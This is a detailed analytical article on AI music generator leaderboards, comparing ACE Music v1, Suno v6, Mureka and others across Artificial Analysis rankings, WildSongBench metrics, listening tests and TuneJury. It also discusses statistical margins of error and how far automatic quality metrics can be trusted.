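Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why Suno's experimental v6-wild was missing from the vocal board. Udio, one of the better-known song generators, was also missing. rgb.ir puts Udio v1.5 Allegro near the bottom of the older boards, fourteenth of fifteen for vocal music with 967 points and sixteenth of eighteen for instrumental music with 954. Udio had stopped users from downloading their songs on 29 October 2025, alongside a deal with Universal Music Group. No source gives this as the reason for Udio's absence, and Artificial Analysis was still ranking the model months after the downloads stopped. By 23 September 2026, Udio had also disappeared from the instrumental board.

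A model's absence from the November vocal board doesn't necessarily mean it is weak. On that September instrumental board, Artificial Analysis ranked StepAudio 3 Music fifth with 1113 points, ahead of Lyria 3 Pro (1102) and Lyria 3.5 (1085). Both Lyria models were on the vocal board, but StepAudio 3 Music wasn't. The rule that a model must write its own lyrics could explain some absences, though Artificial Analysis doesn't say which models it excluded for that reason.

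### Genre rankings

A listener who mostly wants one kind of music would do better with a genre ranking, which visitors to the board can select with a filter.

No outlet reported genre scores for ACE Music v1 or Suno v6. The 量子位 reporter tried several styles with ACE and liked a fast Chinese rap, whose words came through clearly, as well as psychedelic space rock and a solemn choir. The reporter did not compare these with songs from Suno.

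A generator can lead overall while losing in most genres. Suppose evaluators cast 1,000 votes on two generators, A and B, and 40% of the prompts are for pop.

| Genre | Votes | Won by A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Hip-hop | 150 | 71 | 47% |
| Electronic | 150 | 71 | 47% |
| Classical | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| Jazz and blues | 150 | 71 | 47% |
| All genres | 1,000 | 523 | 52.3% |

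A beats B overall by 16 points, the same as ACE's lead over Suno v6. In the genre rankings, A would lead B by about 70 points in pop and trail by about 20 in each of the other four genres. If every genre counted equally, A's average share would be 49.7%, putting B narrowly ahead.

B's lead in hip-hop could easily be chance, because with 150 votes the margin of error on A's share is about 8 percentage points. Even when the four genres A lost are combined, B's lead of 317 wins to 283 is within the margin of error. The only reliable difference is A's lead in pop.

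The real genre rankings have the same problem. If there were ten equally common genres, the margin of error in each would be about 57 points. That would be small enough to check whether ACE's 97-point lead over Mureka V9 held up in jazz, for example, but its 58-point lead over Mureka V9.5 would only just exceed the margin. A genre ranking could not show whether ACE or Suno v6 was better unless one of them was much better in that genre.

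### The instrumental board

DoNews, which put Suno v6 first for instrumental music with 1148 points, doesn't give the runner-up or its score.

It also doesn't state whether ACE Music v1 was on the instrumental board, and no other report makes this clear. If ACE was there, it scored below Suno v6, which came first. Otherwise, Suno's first place isn't evidence of how the two compare on instrumental music. ACE's background in singing doesn't establish that it is weaker elsewhere.

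ACE can make instrumental music. The 量子位 reporter used it for restaurant background music and for the space rock track, which had no singing. But Artificial Analysis can enter a model on the instrumental board only if the service it tests has a way to switch off vocals, such as an instrumental setting or a control that suppresses singing. A model without one can enter only the vocal board. Whether the version of ACE that Artificial Analysis tested had such an option is unknown.

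Suno v6 scored 1148 for instrumental music and 1144 for vocal music. Each score measures only how far it is from that board's own anchor, and evaluators never compare a song with an instrumental track, so the difference doesn't mean that Suno v6 is slightly better without singing.

Using the same anchor on both boards wouldn't solve the problem. If MiniMax Music 3.0 were set at 1000 on each, and then replaced as the anchor by a model that was better at instrumentals but otherwise identical, Suno v6's instrumental score would fall even though its tracks hadn't changed.

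The gap between two models on one board is easier to interpret, because the anchor cancels out. In the scores rgb.ir recorded, Suno V5.5 was 102 points ahead of Eleven Music v2 for vocal music and 125 ahead for instrumental music. It should therefore have won about 64% of their vocal comparisons and 67% of their instrumental ones. Eleven Music seems to have been somewhat further behind Suno for instrumental music, before allowing for the margins of error.

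### Who led before ACE

Another Chinese company had displaced Suno before ACE did. In April 2026, Pixazo's *The AI Model Leaderboard* ranked Mureka V8 first for both vocal and instrumental music, ahead of Suno V5 and Lyria 3 Pro. Pixazo, which sells access to AI models, copies its music scores from a public voting site that it doesn't name. A promotional article, besthub.dev's *Why Enterprises Are Switching from Suno to the Homegrown AI Music Platform*, says V8 came first in both categories on Artificial Analysis.

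| Time in 2026 | Board | First place | Second place | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vocal | Mureka V8, 1145 | not given | not given |
| April | Instrumental | Mureka V8, 1183 | not given | not given |
| About August | Vocal | Suno V5.5, 1171 | Mureka V9, 1162 | 9 |
| About August | Instrumental | Suno V5.5, 1188 | Mureka V9, 1184 | 4 |
| 23 September | Instrumental | Mureka V9, 1177 | Suno V5.5, 1171 | 6 |
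| 3 November | Vocal | Suno v6, 1144 | Suno v6-mini, 1132 | 12 |
| Mid-November | Vocal | ACE Music v1, 1160 | Suno v6, 1144 | 16 |
| Mid-November | Instrumental | Suno v6, 1148 | not given | not given |

DoNews was therefore wrong about Suno's three straight years on top. 量子位's narrower claim, that nothing had beaten Suno's *newest* flagship, is harder to test. Mureka V8 was ahead of every Suno model on the April boards, but Pixazo names only Suno V5, and a newer model may have been released but not listed. When Mureka V9 led Suno V5.5 on 23 September, Suno had already released v6, but it wasn't yet on the instrumental board. 量子位 may be right on a strict reading, but its claim would still mislead readers, because Kunlun had already held first place ahead of the best Suno model in the contest.

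The earlier leads were also small. rgb.ir treated Suno's 4-point August lead in instrumental music as a tie and its 9-point lead in vocals as firmer. But the margin of error on Mureka V9's vocal score alone was 16 points, so neither lead was conclusive, nor was Mureka's 6-point lead in September. If a lead within the margin of error doesn't count as beating Suno, ACE's 16-point lead doesn't clearly count.

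Public votes decided these older rankings, and the set of votes seems to have changed between August and September. Suno V5.5 had 5,995 votes on the instrumental board in rgb.ir's record, but 2,222 on 23 September. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop, but it must have discarded some votes or restarted the count. Over the same period, Suno V5.5 went from leading by 4 points to trailing by 6, though neither model's name changed. When the top models are close, their order can depend on which votes the operator counts.

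Scores from different dates aren't comparable. Mureka V8's score for instrumental music fell from 1183 in April to 1143 in September. For the same reason, Mureka V9's September score of 1177 doesn't place it above ACE, which scored 1160.

The current board can't directly show whether listeners prefer Suno v6 to V5.5, but the older vocal board, used with care, helps because Mureka V9 and Eleven Music v2 were on both. In August V5.5 was 9 points ahead of Mureka V9, and in November v6 was 81 points ahead of it, which suggests an improvement of 72 points. Over the same period, Suno's lead over Eleven Music v2 grew from 102 points to 142, an improvement of only 40. These estimates suggest that Suno v6 would beat V5.5 in between 56% and 60% of comparisons.

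The two estimates differ because the gap between the bridge models shrank from 93 points to 61, a slightly larger change than chance would usually produce. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile replaced public votes with those of its private panel, which may have different tastes or may have heard different tracks. By both estimates, Suno improved by more than the 16 points that separate ACE from v6, so Suno's previous flagship would probably have been well behind ACE.

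## Checking the ranking against other tests

There is little evidence on ACE Music v1 outside the vocal board. Journalists have tried it, but researchers have mostly tested competing and related models, often using software instead of listeners.

### Journalists' own listening

The 量子位 reporter, who offered readers three blind pairs of songs, reacted most strongly to the K-pop pair. The reporter thought ACE's female singer sounded clear, with natural diction and breathing, while Suno's voices seemed to float, as if under a layer of electronic sound. Decrypt praised ACE's vocals and the structure of its songs.

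Decrypt found that ACE had difficulty with niche genres, but 量子位 had no such trouble, even with a piece for African instruments. The two outlets may have chosen different genres, or their results may have differed by chance, since a generator can produce both a good and a bad song from the same request.

The 量子位 reporter thought ACE's Chinese songs were weaker than its foreign-language ones, but described this as a problem for the whole industry. Good recordings of singing are scarce, and it is hard to match lyrics precisely to sound. Chinese is harder still because the pitch of a syllable is part of its meaning, and the melody can conflict with that pitch. The reporter didn't give Suno v6 the same Chinese requests, so this criticism doesn't show that ACE is behind Suno in Chinese.

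Three pairs can't show much about which model is better. If each result were a coin toss, the same model would win all three with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

If the two models were equally good, the chance of one winning every pair would fall below 5% only with six or more pairs. Both outlets were also writing about a model that had just topped a ranking of vocal music, so they may have expected good singing.

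### Suno v6 on WildSongBench

Automatic metrics are quality scores that software computes without asking listeners, which makes them practical to run on hundreds of songs. *YuE2*, the September 2026 paper on an open generator that writes a musical score first, uses nine of them. Its test, WildSongBench, has 192 requests from real users in 15 genre groups, 94 in Chinese and 98 in English. Each generator also receives finished lyrics, so the test, unlike the vocal board, doesn't reward good lyric writing. The standard procedure makes two songs per request and keeps the one with the more accurate lyrics.

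The main measure of song quality is the SongBench average. Software rates each song's musicality, melody, arrangement, structure, instruments, mixing and vocals, and the average weights all seven equally. A second program, SongEval, rates clarity, coherence, memorability, musicality and naturalness.

Three other metrics measure how well a song fits its prompt. In one, Qwen3-Omni, a language model that can process sound, scores the song from 0 to 5 on whether it has the requested voice, genre, mood, instruments, tempo and key. The other two, MuQ-MuLan and AllMusicCaps, convert the style description and the recording into lists of numbers and measure how similar the two lists are.

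The phoneme error rate measures whether the singer delivers the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the song, and the software compares the result with the lyrics, one speech sound (phoneme) at a time:

error rate = (wrong sounds + missing sounds + added sounds) / sounds in the lyrics.

A rate of 8% means about eight errors for every 100 sounds. Some will be the recogniser's own mistakes, so the researchers transcribed most systems' songs four times and kept the best result.

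The table gives some of the results, with scores from the vocal board of 3 November for the models that were on both.

| Model | SongBench average | SongEval average | Prompt fit (0–5) | Phoneme error rate | Vocal board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best of eight | 6.96 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 9.8% | – |
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 11.7% | 1063 |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 4.36 | 4.59 | 8.1% | – |
| YuE2, best of two | 6.73 | 4.26 | 4.68 | 8.4% | – |
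| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 4.22 | 4.59 | 6.0% | – |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 4.31 | 4.63 | 7.6% | 1144 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 6.32 | 4.10 | 4.57 | 24.6% | 998 |
| MiniMax Music 3 | 6.28 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 6.3% | 1000 |
| HeartMuLa | 6.25 | 4.55 | 3.49 | 10.7% | – |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 6.01 | 3.85 | 4.58 | 7.5% | – |

Suno's average SongBench score has fallen with each release since v5, but v6 scores higher than v5.5 on SongEval. The prompt-fit scores also conflict, as v6 has the highest Qwen3-Omni score of the Suno models tested but the lowest MuQ-MuLan score.

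YuE2's score of 6.96 is also inflated, because the researchers picked the best of eight songs mainly by SongBench's musicality rating, which is part of the average they then reported. With the usual two songs, YuE2 scored 6.73, below both Suno v5 and Mureka 9.

ACE has an interest in these results. ACE Studio is one of the institutions listed on *YuE2*, and its logo appears on the project's website, *Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026), by M-A-P, the research group that publishes the model. ACE's chief scientist led the work on YuE2 and was also the first author of *YuE* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues), which described the original generator. So people connected with ACE helped produce a comparison in which Suno's newest model scored poorly. They also published a listening test that Suno v6 won, and that result is easier to trust because it went against their own system.

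ACE Music v1 has no published score on WildSongBench. The paper came out about two months before the model reached the vocal board, and the only ACE model in its tables is the open ACE-Step 1.5. The prompts and scoring code are public, so an outsider could score the model cheaply. Two songs for each of 192 requests would total 384, and ACE's $9.90 subscription allows 500 a month. But the scores would be useful only if the metrics can predict what listeners choose.

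### Where the metrics and the listeners part

*YuE2* reports a listening test in which experts compared the model's best-of-eight songs with songs from six commercial models. The results roughly matched the SongBench averages for older models, but not for Suno v6. The experts preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5 by 57.3% to 30.5%, and were almost evenly divided between YuE2 and Suno v5 (40.4% to 39.9%) and between YuE2 and Mureka 9. The SongBench averages put YuE2 well ahead of Suno v6, but the experts chose Suno's song almost twice as often.

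If ties are split evenly, Suno v6 won about 64% of its comparisons with YuE2, which equals a lead of about 100 Elo points. Since YuE2 was level with Suno v5, v6 should also be about 100 points ahead of v5, even though v6 has a lower SongBench average. Results on the older vocal board also suggested that v6 was better than v5.5.

The same calculation puts Suno v6 about 100 points ahead of Mureka 9, similar to its 81-point lead over Mureka V9 on the vocal board. The two results came from different groups of listeners, who heard songs with different lyrics made from different prompts. This agreement is the best outside support for the board's scores, although it is imprecise. If the evaluations were spread evenly, each comparison had about 335, and the margin of error on the 100-point lead would be at least 50 points.

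The experts' test was in some ways more careful than the vocal board's. The experts had to listen to each song for at least 30 seconds, could call a tie, and judged musicality, vocals, accompaniment, audio quality and fit to the prompt separately from overall quality. The term "expert" may overstate their qualifications, though. Of the 351 participations the listening site recorded, 289 were online sessions with people who had answered calls on X and two sites for sharing code and AI models. The other 62 came from paid annotators who had studied at a conservatory or worked on audio AI.

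SongBench scored Mureka 9 above Suno v6, 6.94 to 6.56. Artificial Analysis's listening ranking has them in the opposite order, and its evaluators should prefer Suno v6 in about 61% of comparisons with Mureka 9. That lead is five times as large as ACE Music v1's lead over Suno v6.

The group M-A-P found a similar conflict in its own system, YuE2. It trained two versions of the decoder, the part that turns the model's output into sound. According to the model's description, *YuE2-3B*, the older version scores higher for musicality on benchmarks, but the newer one sounds better. M-A-P used the older decoder for its published benchmark results and recommends the newer one to users.

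Metrics become even less reliable when developers use them in training. HeartMuLa, an open generator, has the highest SongEval average in the comparison, but its SongBench average is below those of the commercial systems. Its developers had used SongEval to select training songs and to build pairs of better and worse examples, so the model may have learned to score well on SongEval in particular.

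In the test of lyric errors, MiniMax Music 2.6 got about a quarter of the speech sounds wrong and version 3 only 6%, but the two were 2 points apart on the vocal board. The researchers tested the released version of Music 3, which may differ from the one on the board. It also matters that models on the board write their own lyrics. A songwriter who supplied the lyrics would notice if the singer changed or skipped words, but an evaluator who doesn't know the intended words can't hear this unless the result is nonsense.

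### The 2025 study

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, a 2025 study by researchers at ETH Zurich, tested how well metrics matched listeners' judgments of music from 12 models. The researchers gave each model the same 500 descriptions, which produced 6,000 tracks. For 100 of the descriptions, they added real recordings as a thirteenth competitor and paired every track with every other track for the same description. This gave 7,800 pairs, and asking about preference and fit separately doubled that to 15,600 comparisons.

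More than 2,500 people took part through the survey site Prolific. They were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. Each answered six questions and completed an attention check that paired a good recording with white noise.

Most of the quality metrics were versions of the Fréchet audio distance. To compute it, software converts a model's tracks and a collection of real music into lists of numbers, then measures how far apart the two collections are. A smaller distance should mean more realistic music. The result depends on which program does the conversion. The version that matched listeners best used a music-trained variant of CLAP, a program that learns to connect sounds with text.

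That version's ranking of the 12 models has a correlation of about 0.85 with the listeners' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation is high largely because the metric separates strong models from weak ones, but it was less accurate at the top. It put Suno v3 first, Udio second and Suno v3.5 third, while listeners put Suno v3.5 first, about 39 Elo points ahead of Suno v3 and 105 ahead of Udio.

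Another version, based on the sound classifier PANN, put the top three models in the right order but ranked AudioLDM 2 Large fourth, although listeners liked that model least. Without the listeners' votes, a user could not have known which version to trust for the top models and which for the bottom ones.

The models are now old, and the study used only ten-second instrumental clips, with no singing. The researchers cut longer tracks down to the ten seconds with the most energy. A distance between collections of music also can't be used to determine which of two songs is better.

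### TuneJury

TuneJury, which Kim and colleagues published in 2026, does judge individual tracks. It takes a prompt and a recording and gives the recording a score, *s*. The chance that listeners prefer track A to track B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(*s*(A) - *s*(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula without the Elo scale, applied to tracks instead of models. The researchers trained the software on 17,554 pairs that people had judged, including 12,480 from the ETH Zurich study. In 70.9% of the 2,035 pairs held back from training, it picked the track people had preferred.

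That is close to the rate at which two listeners agree with each other, but it is an average over easy and hard pairs. TuneJury was right on 90.8% of 249 pairs built from songs with clearly different ratings, and on 67.4% of the 1,560 test pairs from the ETH Zurich study. Its choice matched the listeners' about 97% of the time when the two tracks' scores were far apart, but only about 46% of the time, no better than chance, when the scores were almost equal.

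A comparison of ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 would contain many close pairs, and the software's mistakes would shrink the difference between the models. Suppose listeners prefer ACE's song in 52.3% of pairs, and TuneJury matches their choice 70.9% of the time whichever model they choose. It would pick ACE's song in

0.523 × 0.709 + 0.477 × 0.291 ≈ 51.0%

of pairs. Telling this apart from an even split would take more than 10,000 pairs. With WildSongBench's 192 prompts, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

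More pairs would help only if the mistakes were random. But Kim and colleagues warn that the software may score everything from an unfamiliar generator too high or too low because it hasn't learned that generator's sound. Scoring more songs wouldn't reduce that bias. The bias might also explain why SongBench undervalued Suno v6, although nobody has shown this.

To fix this, the researchers adjust a new generator's scores using some human votes on its tracks. This takes about 1/25 as much voting data as retraining the software and works about as well. But TuneJury therefore can't independently assess a new generator such as ACE Music v1 until people have voted on its music. The researchers also designed TuneJury for instrumental music.

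Kim and colleagues found that pushing a generator towards higher TuneJury scores can make its tracks worse by other measures. TangoFlux started with low scores, and as they rose, its tracks became closer to real music and fitted their prompts better. A small version of Stable Audio Open started with higher scores, and its tracks got worse on both measures as its scores rose.

### ACE-Step 1.5 against Suno v5

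Comparisons involving ACE-Step 1.5, one of ACE's own open models, show how much results depend on the choice of metric. When Gong and colleagues introduced the model in February 2026, they compared it with Suno v5 using prompts and lyrics written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts covered 20 styles in Chinese and English. WildSongBench later included both models.

| Test | Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | Suno v5 |
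|---|---|---|---|
| ACE's, February | AudioBox, usefulness | 8.09 | 7.87 |
| ACE's, February | AudioBox, enjoyment | 7.42 | 7.69 |
| ACE's, February | SongEval average | 4.67 | 4.65 |
| ACE's, February | Fit to style | 39.1 | 46.8 |
| ACE's, February | Fit to lyrics | 26.3 | 34.2 |
| WildSongBench, September | SongEval average | 3.85 | 4.36 |
| WildSongBench, September | SongBench average | 6.01 | 6.87 |
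| WildSongBench, September | Phoneme error rate (lower is better) | 7.5% | 8.1% |

Meta's AudioBox program rates the quality of recordings. In ACE's comparison, ACE-Step 1.5 had the highest usefulness rating, which estimates how suitable a recording would be as material for other work. Suno v5 was ahead of ACE-Step 1.5 on estimated enjoyment, so either company could get a favourable headline by choosing which rating to report.

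Gong and colleagues measured fit to style and lyrics with ACE's own software, and Suno v5 came out well ahead. That software might be expected to favour ACE, so the result is fairly convincing on style. On lyrics, WildSongBench points slightly the other way.

The SongEval figures are the most worrying, because the same program produced opposite results. ACE-Step 1.5 was slightly ahead in ACE's test and half a point behind on WildSongBench. The prompts differed, and the two teams may have run the model with different settings. A small lead on a metric in a developer's own test may therefore disappear when users write the prompts.

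Gong and colleagues also asked people to compare songs blind. The listeners' votes placed ACE-Step 1.5 between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5, so its narrow SongEval lead over v5 didn't match these listeners' preferences. The paper doesn't give the scores or the number of votes.

### From related models to ACE Music v1

ACE-Step 1.5's results can't substitute for ACE Music v1's. In February, listeners placed ACE-Step 1.5, the open model, below Suno v5, and in November Artificial Analysis's evaluators placed ACE Music v1, the commercial model, above Suno v6. If the experts were right that v6 is about 100 points better than v5, ACE Music v1 must be well over 100 points better than ACE-Step 1.5. Two models from one company can differ by that much, especially since ACE can train its commercial model on preference data from paying musicians.

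YuE2 is a poor substitute for a similar reason. It has the same chief scientist as ACE Music v1 and also writes a musical score first, but its best-of-eight songs were about 100 points behind Suno v6, while ACE Music v1 was 16 points ahead. Unless the two panels had very different tastes, ACE Music v1 is much stronger than YuE2, and YuE2's test results would understate its quality.

Apart from the vocal board, the only listening evidence about ACE Music v1 itself comes from the articles by Decrypt and 量子位. They make it plausible that the model sings well, but they cover too few songs to confirm a lead that would change the winner in only about one comparison in 43.
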